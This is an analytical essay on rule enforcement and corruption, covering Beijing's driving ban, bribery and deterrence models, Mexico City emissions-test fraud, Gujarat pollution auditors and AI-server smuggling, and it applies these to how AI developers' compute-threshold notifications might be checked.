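Both studies date from 2010 and concern the same ban, but they measured different things. The garage was in the centre, so an offender had to pass many cameras to reach it, while the diaries covered the whole metropolitan area. A driver planning to break the ban might also avoid a garage that records every plate. Viard and Fu acknowledge they don't know whether the garage is representative of Beijing's traffic.

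False plates would also widen the gap between the garage records and the diaries. A driver who uses a borrowed plate with a permitted digit counts as law-abiding in the garage records but as an offender in the diaries, because the interviewers asked about the household's own car. Wang and colleagues could not tell how their 349 drivers had broken the ban, but they say some may have covered the plate or borrowed a plate or another car. If anyone borrowed a car with a permitted number, the diary count includes a person who did nothing illegal.

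The diary sample consists of trips, so it appears to leave out owners who responded to the ban by staying at home, as some probably did. Viard and Fu found that television viewing during the banned hours rose by 11 to 15 per cent among self-employed people, who can choose when to work, but did not change among hourly workers with fixed schedules. Leaving out owners who stayed at home makes the share of offenders look larger than it was among all restricted owners. But Wang and colleagues also excluded trips with several stops, which they thought more likely to break the ban, and so regard their estimate as a lower limit.

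Air quality offers a rough check on both. Viard and Fu estimate that the weekly ban reduced particle pollution by 7.9 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.2 to 10.7. Motor vehicles produced about half of these particles, so full compliance, which would have removed a fifth of the traffic, should have cut pollution by about 10 per cent. If 47.8 per cent of the restricted owners drove anyway, the expected fall would be only 5.2 per cent, at the bottom of the interval. This slightly favours the garage evidence. However, the published version of the paper, from 2015, raised the estimated reduction to about a fifth, according to Environment for Development. That is more than the weekly ban could achieve on these assumptions even if everyone obeyed it, so the estimate is too unstable to show how many people did.

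Both counts are most likely about right for the driving they covered. Drivers almost always obeyed where there were many cameras and police, and far less often elsewhere. But a figure close to half is still implausibly high for all restricted owners, given the people the diaries missed.

### Breaking the rule or escaping its marker

A driver who leaves the plate uncovered and drives on the banned day breaks the rule, but the marker still works because a camera can read the plate and the police can send a fine. An authority can respond to such offences with more cameras or bigger fines. Until January 2011, Beijing could fine a driver only once a day, so someone who had already been fined could drive until evening without risking another. The city then allowed another fine after three hours.

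Extra cameras don't help when drivers cover, remove or swap their plates, because the cameras only record more false or missing numbers. Resources for the Future mentions a small black market in plates in Beijing. A missing plate attracts attention, and in the garage in Viard and Fu's study, cars without plates never made up more than 1.3 per cent of the day's entries. A copied plate is harder to catch because it looks normal and its number belongs to a real car. The camera reads a permitted number, and if the driver commits another offence, the fine goes to the owner of the original. To find the copy, an official needs a second fact to compare with the plate, such as the registered make and colour, or a sighting of the same number across town a few minutes earlier. Nobody has counted cars with copied plates well, since a good copy leaves no trace in the records researchers use.

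Other drivers avoid the ban legally by leaving before it starts, using another car or buying one that is exempt. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 92 owners, or 12.6 per cent, left home between 6 and 7 a.m. on their banned day. Some may always have left at that hour, but Wang and colleagues suspect that others were avoiding the ban, and count them as complying. Police can do nothing about such drivers, however visible the plates are. Only a change in the rule, such as longer hours or a limit on new cars, can stop them from avoiding it.

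Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which half of the families with one car planned to buy another to get round the ban, and market data showing that sales of cheap used cars had doubled. At the end of 2010 Beijing began to limit new cars by allocating number plates by lottery, and it issued 240,000 in 2011, compared with 700,000 the year before. But plans are poor evidence of purchases, and according to the review of 235 papers, only 2.2 per cent of Beijing households own more than one car. Congestion did return to nearly its old level in 2010, but incomes were rising and many families were buying their first car.

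The same distinctions apply to a compute threshold. A developer who trains a model above 10^25 FLOP and doesn't notify the Commission breaks the rule. One who declares a false total also tampers with the marker. One who redesigns the project so that no model passes the threshold may have broken no law, and an authority that counted only violations would record that developer as compliant.

### Ships that can switch off their marker

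Many ships carry an automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder that broadcasts the vessel's identity, position and course. It exists mainly to prevent collisions, but coastguards and researchers also use the signals to see who is fishing where. A captain who doesn't want to be followed can switch it off, whereas a number plate stays readable unless someone tampers with it.

In a 2024 *Nature* study, Paolo and colleagues measured how many vessels AIS misses by comparing its records with satellite images. Roughly three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data. Many fishing vessels have no legal duty to carry a transponder, so the figure measures how incomplete the marker is. The number of captains who illegally turned off a transponder remains unknown.

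A police officer who sees a car without a plate knows at once that something is wrong, but an official who watches only AIS signals cannot detect a ship that is not transmitting. Finding that ship requires a source of information the crew does not control, such as satellite radar, which the steel hull reflects whatever the crew does. A notification to the Commission resembles the AIS signal, because officials can notice that one is missing only if they learn of the model some other way.

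### Visibility, cost and substitutes

Drivers in Beijing broke the ban more often when heading further out of the centre, where plates were just as easy to read but there were fewer officers and cameras. The garage had a nearly complete list of the offenders who parked there, but it had no duty to pass the list on. Visibility therefore helps only when someone is looking and can act on what they see.

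Obeying costs some people much more than others. In surveys, drivers said they would pay $54 to $107 a year in Beijing and $88 to $133 in Mexico City to be exempt from the driving ban, Environment for Development reports. With about fifty banned days a year, that is one to three dollars a day. The repeat fine in Beijing was about $15, although a fine deters drivers only in proportion to their chance of having to pay it. The survey figures are averages, and a commuter with a rush-hour trip and no easy alternative may value the car that day at far more than $15. The averages may also be too low, because drivers who already ignore the ban have little reason to pay for an exemption.

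Whether obeying a rule achieves anything depends on what people do instead. Environment for Development attributes the better results of Beijing's driving ban partly to public transport, which gave drivers a clean alternative, and partly to the difficulty of buying another car there. Beijing's ban also covered fewer hours and a smaller area. In Mexico City, the easiest alternatives included taking a high-polluting taxi or making the trip on another day, so drivers could comply without polluting less.

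A reporting duty is much milder than a driving ban, because the developer can still go ahead with the training run. Filling in the notification takes almost no effort. The safety duties that follow are expensive, but a company that already meets most of them has little to gain from not reporting. A developer is more tempted not to report if it would have to start from scratch on those duties, or if it can get a similar model while staying under the threshold. Such a developer also has nothing like the licence plate that cameras can read on a car in central Beijing.

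## How do fines, detection and bribes decide whether a rule is obeyed?

A driver deciding whether to break a traffic rule in central Beijing could weigh a known fine against a good chance of passing a camera. Economists describe this kind of choice with the model in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1968), which covers tax evasion and traffic offences as well as robbery. Becker assumed that people break a law if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with the same time and money. In his account, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. His reasoning is therefore easy to apply to a company that must decide whether to tell an authority about an AI model.

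### The deterrence condition

Suppose that staying silent saves a company an amount c, mostly the cost of the safety duties that would follow a notification. With probability p, the authority discovers the silence and imposes a fine F. Silence then costs the company pF on average, which is the expected penalty. A company that cares only about averages will notify if

c < pF

and stay silent if c is larger than pF.

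The detection probability p has to cover every step before the company pays a fine. An official has to learn that the model exists, show that its training passed the threshold and defend the fine in court. If the chance of learning about the model is 10 per cent and the chance of then completing the other two steps is 50 per cent, p is 5 per cent.

### A worked illustration

Suppose an invented company with an annual turnover of $40 billion saves $20 million by not reporting a model. If the largest possible fine is $1 million, the company comes out $19 million ahead even if it is certain to be caught, so the fine cannot deter it. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover, the European maximum, would be $1.2 billion. The expected penalty would then exceed the $20 million saving once the probability of detection, p, is above 20/1,200, which is about 1.7 per cent, or one in sixty.

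The result depends heavily on the $20 million saving. A company that already does most of the safety work might save only $1 million, and the p needed for the larger fine to deter it would then be less than 0.1 per cent. A $1 million limit is also less of a problem when the duty is cheap to obey, like New York's registration form, than when obeying it costs millions.

The 3 per cent is a ceiling, and a company will base its decision on the fine it expects. If it expects $120 million, a tenth of the maximum, p must exceed 16.7 per cent. If it expects $24 million, the authority would have to catch more than five out of every six companies that don't report.

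### Why a state prefers high fines to more inspectors

A company that cares only about its expected cost responds to the probability of being fined, p, multiplied by the size of the fine, F. A 2 per cent chance of paying $1.2 billion and a 24 per cent chance of paying $100 million both have an expected cost of $24 million. But raising p costs the state more than raising F, because it has to pay for more investigators and court time, while a legislature can raise F by changing a number in a statute. Fines also use few resources, since the money passes from the offender to the public, whereas a prison sentence uses up guards, buildings and the prisoner's time.

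Becker showed that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the state does best by cutting p almost to zero and raising F until their product reaches the level it wants. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. Governments were under constant pressure to keep police spending down, and harsher sentences seemed to make up for weaker policing at no obvious cost.

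One limit on this strategy is that people have to impose the punishment. Becker noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the penalty is very high, so a larger F can lower p or make each conviction more expensive. If regulators in Brussels hesitated to impose a billion-dollar fine for failing to file a form, that would lower p in the same way.

Offenders also cannot pay more than they have, so *Corruption and optimal law enforcement* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2001) caps the fine at the offender's wealth. In the EU, a new laboratory with rich investors and no customers faces a fine of at most €15 million. If not reporting saves it more than that, the threat of detection cannot deter it.

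Very high fines can also leave no room to punish worse offences more heavily. Economists call the added deterrent against committing a worse offence marginal deterrence, and Polinsky and Shavell give it as a reason to keep some fines below the maximum. The EU sets the same maximum fine for failing to notify and for misleading the AI Office. A company that already expects the full fine for failing to notify therefore risks little more by giving a false answer, unless the Commission adds the two fines together.

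Economists disagree about whether a fine should grow with the offender's income. Becker thought it should depend on the harm done and the cost of catching the offender, not on the offender's wealth. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, derived a more general rule in which the right punishment can be higher or lower than the damage. A maximum fine based on turnover has a practical advantage over a fixed maximum, since a sum that would ruin a small developer may be trivial for a large one. But it also gives the large developer more reason to fight the fine. Becker observed that high earners who face prison spend more on lawyers, appeals and even bribes, because they lose more from a conviction. The same should be true of a company that faces a fine of $1.2 billion, and whatever it spends on its defence lowers p.

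In Becker's model, the certainty of punishment deters offenders more than its severity only if they like risk, although many judges believe that certainty matters more in general. Raising the chance of being caught by 10% adds as much to the expected penalty as raising the fine by 10%, but the larger fine also makes the outcome more of a gamble. Cautious people dislike that added risk, so they respond more to the fine. It is unclear whether an AI developer that has staked most of its money on one training run is cautious or likes risk.

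### When the official will take a bribe

So far the official who discovers the model has been honest. Polinsky and Shavell also consider an official who can keep quiet in return for a payment. After discovery, the company owes F unless the official says nothing, so it will pay any bribe smaller than F. An official with nothing to fear will accept any bribe above zero, so any amount between zero and F suits both.

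The size of the bribe depends on bargaining power. If the official can capture a share λ of what the company saves, the bribe is λF. With equal bargaining power λ is one half, so a company facing a $10,000 fine pays a $5,000 bribe instead. The company anticipates this when deciding whether to break the rule, so it compares c with pF/2. Because bribery halves the expected penalty, the authority must double the probability of detection to get the same deterrence. Deterring the company in the illustration would require the following detection probabilities.

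| Fine the company expects | Needed if officials are honest | Needed if it can pay half the fine as a bribe |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | No p is high enough | No p is high enough |
| $24 million | Above 83% | No p is high enough |
| $120 million | Above 16.7% | Above 33.3% |
| $1.2 billion | Above 1.7% | Above 3.3% |

Now suppose that investigators uncover the bribe with probability q, and that the official then loses S, which includes the job, the pension and any fine. Taking the bribe costs the official qS on average, so no smaller payment will do. The company still won't pay more than F. A bribe is therefore possible only if

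qS < F.

If S is $3 million and q is 5 per cent, the official needs a bribe of at least $150,000. When the fine is $100,000, the company would rather pay the fine, so no bribe takes place. When the fine is $1 million, any bribe between $150,000 and $1 million leaves both better off. When the fine is $1.2 billion, the upper limit rises to $1.2 billion. A legislature that raises F without changing q or S therefore widens the range of bribes that both would accept.

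The full condition in Polinsky and Shavell has two more terms. If the company pays its own penalty G when the bribe comes to light, and the official earns a reward r for reporting the offence, bribery happens only if

q(S + G) < F − r.

The shorter condition sets both G and r to zero, which favours the company. If the company must at least pay the original fine once the bribe is discovered, G equals F and the condition becomes qS < (1 − q)F. The difference is slight when q is small. To stop a higher fine from making bribery more attractive, the state would have to tie the penalty for bribery to the fine, at a multiple of at least 1/q. If q is 5 per cent, the penalty would have to be at least twenty times the fine.

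A higher fine still helps when officials are corrupt, because it raises the bribe they can demand. If the official and the offender have equal bargaining power, each extra dollar of fine adds 50 cents to the bribe. Polinsky and Shavell consider doubling a fine from $100 to $200, which raises the bribe from $50 to $100, the amount the state originally intended the offender to pay. Doubling the fine isn't possible if it is already at its limit, and it makes offending companies that don't bribe anyone pay twice the intended amount.

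Equal bargaining is probably too optimistic an assumption for very large fines. Half of a $1.2 billion fine would be a $600 million bribe, which an official could hardly hide or spend, and most would settle for far less. If the official would accept $10 million, being caught would cost the company less than it saved by staying silent, so it would stay silent even if it were certain that the official would find the model.

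Some bribes fail because the two sides don't trust each other. An official who has taken the money can come back for more, and a company that has paid can threaten to expose the official. Polinsky and Shavell point out that the official can rule out further demands by handing over the evidence or by never collecting any. Under a reporting duty, it is easy to collect none, since the official only has to avoid asking for a compute figure, and this also leaves little for an investigator to find.

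### Paying inspectors to be honest

If low pay makes bribes tempting, the state can pay its inspectors more. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed raising wages and monitoring performance so that an honest career would be worth more than a corrupt one. Higher pay increases S because an official who earns more than other employers would offer has more to lose. They set wages over two periods, starting with the last because an official close to retirement has the least future pay at stake. They also considered making officials post a bond, a deposit they would lose if caught.

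An official refuses a bribe b only if qS is greater than b. With q at 5 per cent, S must be more than twenty times the bribe, so an official would turn down $10 million only if the job were worth more than $200 million, which no government pays. Higher wages can stop an inspector from accepting a few thousand dollars to overlook a smoking chimney, but when a company has hundreds of millions at stake, raising q makes more sense. If investigators uncovered half of all bribes, S would only have to exceed twice b. Those investigators must be honest too, which Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity.

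Becker and Stigler also proposed giving enforcers a share of the victims' compensation. *The Private Enforcement of Law*, a response to their article, argues that private enforcement is clearly better than public enforcement in fewer areas than they believed. Private enforcement is poorly suited to missing notifications, because there is usually no identifiable victim who could claim compensation.

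#### Commissions

A state can also pay an inspector a commission for each violation reported. An inspector who takes a bribe loses the commission, so the bribe has to be bigger. If the commission is at least F − q(S + G), no bribe can satisfy both sides. For the $1 million fine above, with no separate penalty on the company, the commission would have to be $850,000. For the $1.2 billion fine, it would have to be nearly the whole fine.

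Inspectors also have to work to find violations. *Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) studies a factory and the inspector who monitors its pollution, and finds that a higher penalty for corruption can lead to more pollution. A likely reason is that a corrupt inspector looks for violations in the hope of being paid to ignore them. If heavier penalties remove that hope and nothing replaces it, the inspector has less reason to look and the factory has less reason to be careful. Mookherjee and Png still conclude that bribes are an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate them. According to the Muwatin Institute's summary of the paper, the best way to do this is to make reporting a violation more profitable to the inspector than taking a bribe.

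Mookherjee and Png conclude that bribery should be eliminated, which Polinsky and Shavell attribute to the assumption that fines have no upper limit. In Polinsky and Shavell's own model, wealth limits the fines, and some corruption usually remains whatever commission enforcers are paid.

Commissions may also lead several inspectors to chase the same offender, and they give inspectors no reason to do work for which a colleague would collect the money. Inspectors who live on commissions lose income if everybody obeys. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* argues that they may therefore monitor less intensively than the state would like.

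#### Extortion and false accusation

The worst danger of a commission is that an inspector can earn it by accusing an innocent company, which Polinsky and Shavell call framing. If the state discovers a false accusation with probability x, and the inspector then returns the commission r and pays a fine K, framing pays when (1 − x)r is greater than xK. An inspector who can credibly threaten a false accusation can also extort money from the company.

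Extortion weakens a rule because innocent people have to pay as well as offenders. If an offender can expect to lose $1,000 and an innocent person $200, obeying the rule saves only $800. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples, an honest system deters everyone whose gain from the offence is below $1,100, but uncontrolled bribery and extortion lower that threshold to $539.

The same example can also include penalties for corruption and a reward for inspectors. If the fine for the offence is $10,000, a reward of up to $638 is too small to make framing people worthwhile, but stopping bribery takes a reward of $8,000. The best reward is $638, so bribery continues, at about $7,546 a bribe, but the system now deters everyone who would gain less than $935 from the offence. In a variant where inspectors bargain less well and have fewer chances to frame people, the best reward is $9,600,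 which ends bribery but not extortion.

They also reach the odd conclusion that the state shouldn't punish extortion. In their model, an inspector who can't extort money will go ahead with the false accusation, which hurts the innocent person more. They add that punishing extortion can be worthwhile if an inspector has to work to create chances for framing, or is only bluffing.

A dishonest inspector could easily exploit a compute threshold, because compute figures are approximate and a developer just under the limit may struggle to prove it. Paying inspectors large commissions would be risky in such cases unless someone independent could check their calculations.

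### A lower penalty for coming forward

All this effort goes into finding companies that the authority doesn't know about. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied the effect of offering a lower penalty, a, to those who admit an offence. An offender who stays silent expects to lose pF, the probability of being caught times the fine, so admitting the offence is worthwhile if a is no more than pF. If the state sets a equal to pF, breaking the rule costs the same on average as before and just as many people break it, but the authority no longer has to examine those who have come forward.

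An authority that examines a tenth of 1,000 companies carries out 100 examinations. If 200 of those companies are in violation and the lower penalty for self-reporting leads them all to confess, the authority examines only a tenth of the other 800. That takes 80 examinations, 20 fewer, and deters as many violations as before. The authority still has to examine some companies, because without the threat of discovery none would have a reason to confess.

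The notification duty already has this form, since the developer reports itself and by doing so takes on the cost of the safety duties. Replacing *a* with that cost in Kaplow and Shavell's condition gives the deterrence condition again.

Kaplow and Shavell's result is more relevant to developers who have already missed the deadline. With p at 2 per cent and a fine of $1.2 billion, the company in the illustration expects to lose $24 million by staying silent. Their offender already has the gain from the offence, but a developer that comes forward has to start the safety work it was avoiding. If that work will cost another $15 million, the company will come forward only if the penalty for late notice is $9 million or less, so a penalty far below the maximum can still be too high.

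When investigators have little evidence, p is low and only a large discount will persuade people to report, but a small one is enough once investigators have a strong case. Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts offered in practice were often too small to get many people to report.

Handling reports costs money too. If an examination costs k and processing a report costs d, self-reporting saves money only when pk is greater than (1 − p)d. With p at 2 per cent and examinations at $1 million each, processing a report has to cost less than about $20,400. Self-reporting also saves little when officers are already posted to watch everyone. A junction would need the same number of police officers even if some drivers announced their illegal turns in advance. Similarly, an authority that inspected satellite images of every large data centre would need the same images however many companies came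 forward.

Mistakes by examiners strengthen the case for self-reporting. If examiners clear a tenth of the guilty and condemn a fifth of the innocent, the gap between the expected fines for offenders and for innocent people shrinks by 30 per cent. The authority has to examine more people to restore that gap, so it gains more from each examination that self-reporting lets it skip.

Kaplow and Shavell suggest several reasons why some offenders still don't report themselves. The discount may be too small, or they may underestimate the fine or the chance of discovery. Some don't know they have broken a rule, like a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is on a list of toxic substances. A developer that has left synthetic data out of its compute total could be similarly unaware, and neither a bigger fine nor a bigger discount would lead it to report. Others know that the authority is unlikely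 to find them in their circumstances.

### Reputation, repetition and beliefs about detection

A company that is caught usually loses more than the fine. Becker's F stands for the monetary value of any punishment, so it can include lost customers, staff or investors. If F is instead the fine alone, and L is what the company expects to lose in these other ways when caught, the deterrence condition becomes c < p(F + L). With a fine of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of detection, the company in the illustration would notify only if it expected reputational losses of more than $199 million. A late form alone seems unlikely to do that much damage, but it might if it came to light after the unreported model had caused a serious accident.

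Concern for its reputation also makes a company willing to pay an official more to stay silent. A bribe spares it both the fine, F, and the loss from bad publicity, L, so the most it will offer rises from F to F + L. Publicity therefore deters best when someone other than the official, such as an employee or a journalist, can reveal the violation.

Repeated penalties help only if they grow faster than the savings. New York's fine of $1,000 a day for failing to register would take almost 55 years to reach $20 million. A maximum fine that rises from $1 million to $3 million for later violations is still far below that sum. But discovery usually ends a company's failure to report as well as bringing a fine, so a company caught early loses the rest of its expected savings.

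The chance of detection, p, grows over time, but companies care less about distant losses. If an authority has a 2 per cent chance each year of discovering an unreported model, and the years are independent, its chance over five years is about 9.6 per cent. A firm that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year treats a $1.2 billion fine five years away as about $745 million today, which raises the detection probability needed in the illustration from 1.7 to 2.7 per cent.

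A company decides whether to notify using its own estimate of p. Suppose it thinks its chance of detection is equally likely to be zero or 4 per cent. The average is 2 per cent, which makes the expected penalty $24 million, and a risk-neutral company notifies. An authority with weak methods can therefore gain from keeping them secret, but it loses that advantage if companies can work out their own chances. If half of them know that nobody can find their models and the other half know they face a 4 per cent chance, the first half stay silent, even though the average is still 2 per cent.

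Experience changes these beliefs. Drivers in Beijing could learn where the cameras were from their own fines and their neighbours'. AI developers have no such record yet, so when an authority first fines a company for failing to notify, or other developers first discover that a company got away with it, they could all judge the risk differently.

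## What has bribery done to inspections in practice?

A company and an inspector who agree on a bribe both have reason to hide it, so direct evidence is scarce. Researchers have had to look for odd patterns in inspectors' records, or repeat the inspectors' measurements and compare the results. The best evidence of this kind comes from car emissions tests in Mexico City and pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The closest case involving AI hardware is an American prosecution over smuggled servers, in which prosecutors allege that the defendants tried to deceive inspectors but do not allege bribery.

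### Emissions tests in Mexico City

Since 1990 Mexico City has required every car to pass an emissions test twice a year. A car that passes gets a windscreen sticker, so police can easily spot a car that hasn't passed. In 2003 the Federal District, the core of the city, had 80 licensed test centres, all but three of them private. Oliva (2015), in *Environmental Regulations and Corruption*, used the centres' records to estimate how many drivers had paid a bribe to pass.

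The authorities had tried to make cheating difficult. The equipment sent each reading straight to a computer, and technicians could not type one in. Ministry staff made unannounced visits, and every centre needed surveillance cameras with a public video feed. But technicians still typed in the car's details from its registration card. Oliva (2012) explains in an earlier draft of the same paper that a bribed technician could enter the details of a dirty car while the equipment measured a clean one, usually another customer's. Mexicans called the clean car an *auto madrina*, or donor car. In 2002 newspaper reporters took a car that exceeded the limits to seven centres, and six of them passed it for a "tip" of $5 to $40.

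A donor car leaves a trace in the records. One car gives similar readings each time, so consecutive tests look alike even when the records list very different vehicles. Oliva checked each centre with a regression of the form

r(t) = γ·r(t−1) + β·x(t) + ν(t)

where r(t) is the reading for one pollutant, r(t−1) is the reading from the test just before it in the same lane, x(t) stands for known features of the car and the test, such as age, engine size and time of day, and ν(t) is whatever remains unexplained. If every car supplies its own exhaust, the previous reading does not help to predict the next one, and γ is zero. A positive γ suggests donor cars. It could also arise if similar cars arrived together, for example from one company's fleet, so Oliva controlled for readings taken at about the same time in neighbouring lanes.

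Sixty-three of the 80 centres failed this check at the 5 per cent level, at which chance alone would flag about four if all were honest. A second method, which compared the real order of the tests with random reshufflings, flagged 75. Consecutive readings were also more alike when the tests were less than five minutes apart than when they were 15 to 20 minutes apart, as one would expect if technicians had left the same car connected.

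None of this identifies individual cheats. To estimate their number, Oliva took the centres with the least sign of cheating, worked out how often each type of car passed there, and looked for surplus passes elsewhere. Her simplest calculation compares the overall pass rate of 78.6 per cent with 75.9 per cent at the cleanest centres. If a share b of drivers pay, and a bribe guarantees a pass, then

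0.786 = b + (1 − b) × 0.759

which makes b about 11 per cent. Her full model, which also covers drivers who take the test again or skip it, gives 9.6 per cent. That is probably too low, because owners of dirty cars may seek out corrupt centres and leave unusually clean cars at the others. When she used a slightly less clean group of centres for comparison, the estimate rose to 14 per cent. All these figures are for older cars that could not qualify for an exemption from the weekly driving ban. So most centres sold passes, but only about one driver in ten bought one.

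The bribe was about $20, a quarter of the lowest fine for missing the test. In the model of bribery, it would be half the fine if both sides had equal bargaining power. Drivers probably paid less because they could go to another centre or take the test again. A test cost $16, every second attempt was free, and drivers could try as often as they liked.

Cheap retests also limit what an anti-corruption campaign could achieve. In the 2012 draft, Oliva simulated enforcement strict enough to make bribes too expensive for everyone. Fewer than 1 per cent of owners repaired their cars in response, while most accepted a higher risk of failing and having to retest. When she added a charge for every retest and a higher fine for skipping the test, about 4 per cent chose repairs. This would prevent 1,443 tons of pollution, roughly half a day of the city's vehicle emissions, and save about four lives a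 year.

She valued the policy's benefit at $1.5 million and its cost to car owners at $3.7 million, and concluded that it wasn't worth it. However, $2.2 million of that cost is fees paid to test centres, which are a transfer rather than a loss to society. Excluding the fees, costs and benefits are about equal, unless the costs recur at every half-yearly test, as her conclusion implies. Either way, ending the bribes would do little to reduce air pollution as long as honest drivers had an easy way to pass without repairing anything.

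### Factory auditors in Gujarat

In Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors hoped to be hired again the next year, whereas a technician in Mexico City might never see the same driver again. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. According to a summary by Duflo and colleagues, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 per cent. Out of every 59 plants in violation, the auditors cleared at least 52, typically by reporting a figure just below the limit.

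Auditors had a reason to file false reports even without a bribe, because an auditor who reported a violation could expect the factory to hire someone more accommodating the following year. Duflo and colleagues measured false reports rather than payments, so their figures don't separate any outright bribery from the fear of losing a client.

The researchers also tested a reform in a two-year experiment on 473 plants with the state's environmental regulator. About half the plants stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so plants could not choose their auditors or withhold payment. A second team remeasured a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their reports were accurate.

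Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Their owners had no easy retest to rely on, and the regulator could punish serious violators once it had a truthful report.

Because the changes were introduced together, their separate effects can't be measured from the experiment. Random assignment and pooled pay removed the reason to please the factory. The repeat checks made laziness as well as dishonesty risky, but they required measuring the same thing twice. A factory chimney is usually still smoking when the second team arrives, but once a training run has ended, only the model and whatever records the developer kept remain.

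### Smuggled chips and dummy servers

American rules require a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Meta used up to 16,000 chips to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, so 140,000 would be enough for nearly nine clusters of that size, though 10,000 would not be enough for one. The researchers also reported that the Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia.

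In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The main account is the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers as if for its own use, had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The department says that at least $510 million worth were diverted over a few weeks in April and May 2025 and gives no figure for the rest of the period, though press reports tend to treat the whole $2.5 billion as smuggled.

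The department alleges that the defendants tried to deceive two sets of inspectors. To mislead the manufacturer's own compliance staff, they allegedly put thousands of dummy servers, or non-working replicas, where the real ones were supposed to be. Some of the dummies stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. The defendants allegedly used some of the dummies again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not claim that it fooled the officer.

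If the stickers carried the numbers of the servers the company had really bought, an inspector who checked them against a sales list or chip registry would have found a match. Switching on a few machines would have been a better check, because the dummies did not work.

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection. His plea establishes his guilt on those counts, but it doesn't necessarily confirm every detail in the indictment, and it proves nothing against the other two men. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and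 Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

None of the charges is for bribery. The closest allegation concerns the company's internal controls. As the Southeast Asian customer's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance team stopped some shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the shipments released, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the customer had enough data-centre space for its purchases. The summary mentions no payment to the auditor.

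Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company also pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes another case, over an alleged plan to ship chips through Thailand. Prosecutors can charge only the schemes they discover, so these cases don't show how often inspectors are deceived.

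Higher pay for inspectors and heavier sentences for corruption do not help against a dummy server, because an inspector who has been fooled has found no violation to hide. More time, better tools and the right to open the machine might help.

### Who would inspect a training run?

There is no public case of an official, an auditor or a hosting company falsifying or suppressing a report about training compute, for money or any other reason. That is only weak evidence of honesty, because the reporting duties are new and nobody has remeasured a sample of declared figures as the second team did in Gujarat. Any argument about corruption in this field therefore has to start from who would check the reports and what they would stand to lose.

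Officials, such as those at the EU's AI Office, are the obvious inspectors. Bribing them would be a serious crime, but the hope of a job is a legal and much vaguer influence. AI developers want people with the same rare skills and can pay far more than a government. An official who expects to apply to a developer in two years may be reluctant to accuse it of hiding a model. Banning such moves would reduce the temptation, but it would also make it harder to recruit people who can recognise a false compute figure.

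Outside auditors are more exposed. If a developer selects and pays the auditor for the safety audits that Illinois will require, the arrangement resembles the old system in Gujarat. An auditor can be independent in the sense that it owns no shares in the developer, yet still depend on the developer for next year's fee.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the market matters. Suppose an auditor has n clients, each worth the same amount in future profit. If it reports a violation, it loses that client. If it hides the violation, a repeat check exposes it with probability q, and it then loses all n. Honesty leaves it with n − 1 clients, and lying leaves it with (1 − q)n on average. Honesty therefore pays only if

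q > 1/n.

To deter an auditor with 20 factory clients from lying, the chance of exposure must be above 5 per cent. For an auditor with four AI developers as clients, it must be above 25 per cent, and an auditor with a single client has nothing further to lose by lying. Very few companies train models above the legal thresholds, so their auditors are likely to have few such clients, although a large accounting firm would also be risking its other business. If an authority assigned auditors at random and paid them from a common fund, they would lose no income by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of a repeat check would be enough to deter lying.

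That reform would be harder to carry out for AI than it was in Gujarat. Only a handful of auditors are qualified, so assigning them at random would make little difference, and each might still hope to sell the developer other services, such as security testing or advice. Developers could also object to showing their most valuable secrets to a firm they had not chosen. A safety audit requires more judgement than a pollution reading from a chimney. Two honest auditors could disagree about whether a company had followed its own safety framework, so a lenient verdict is hard to prove false. A second auditor could more easily check a compute total, provided that the developer has kept the records and must share them.

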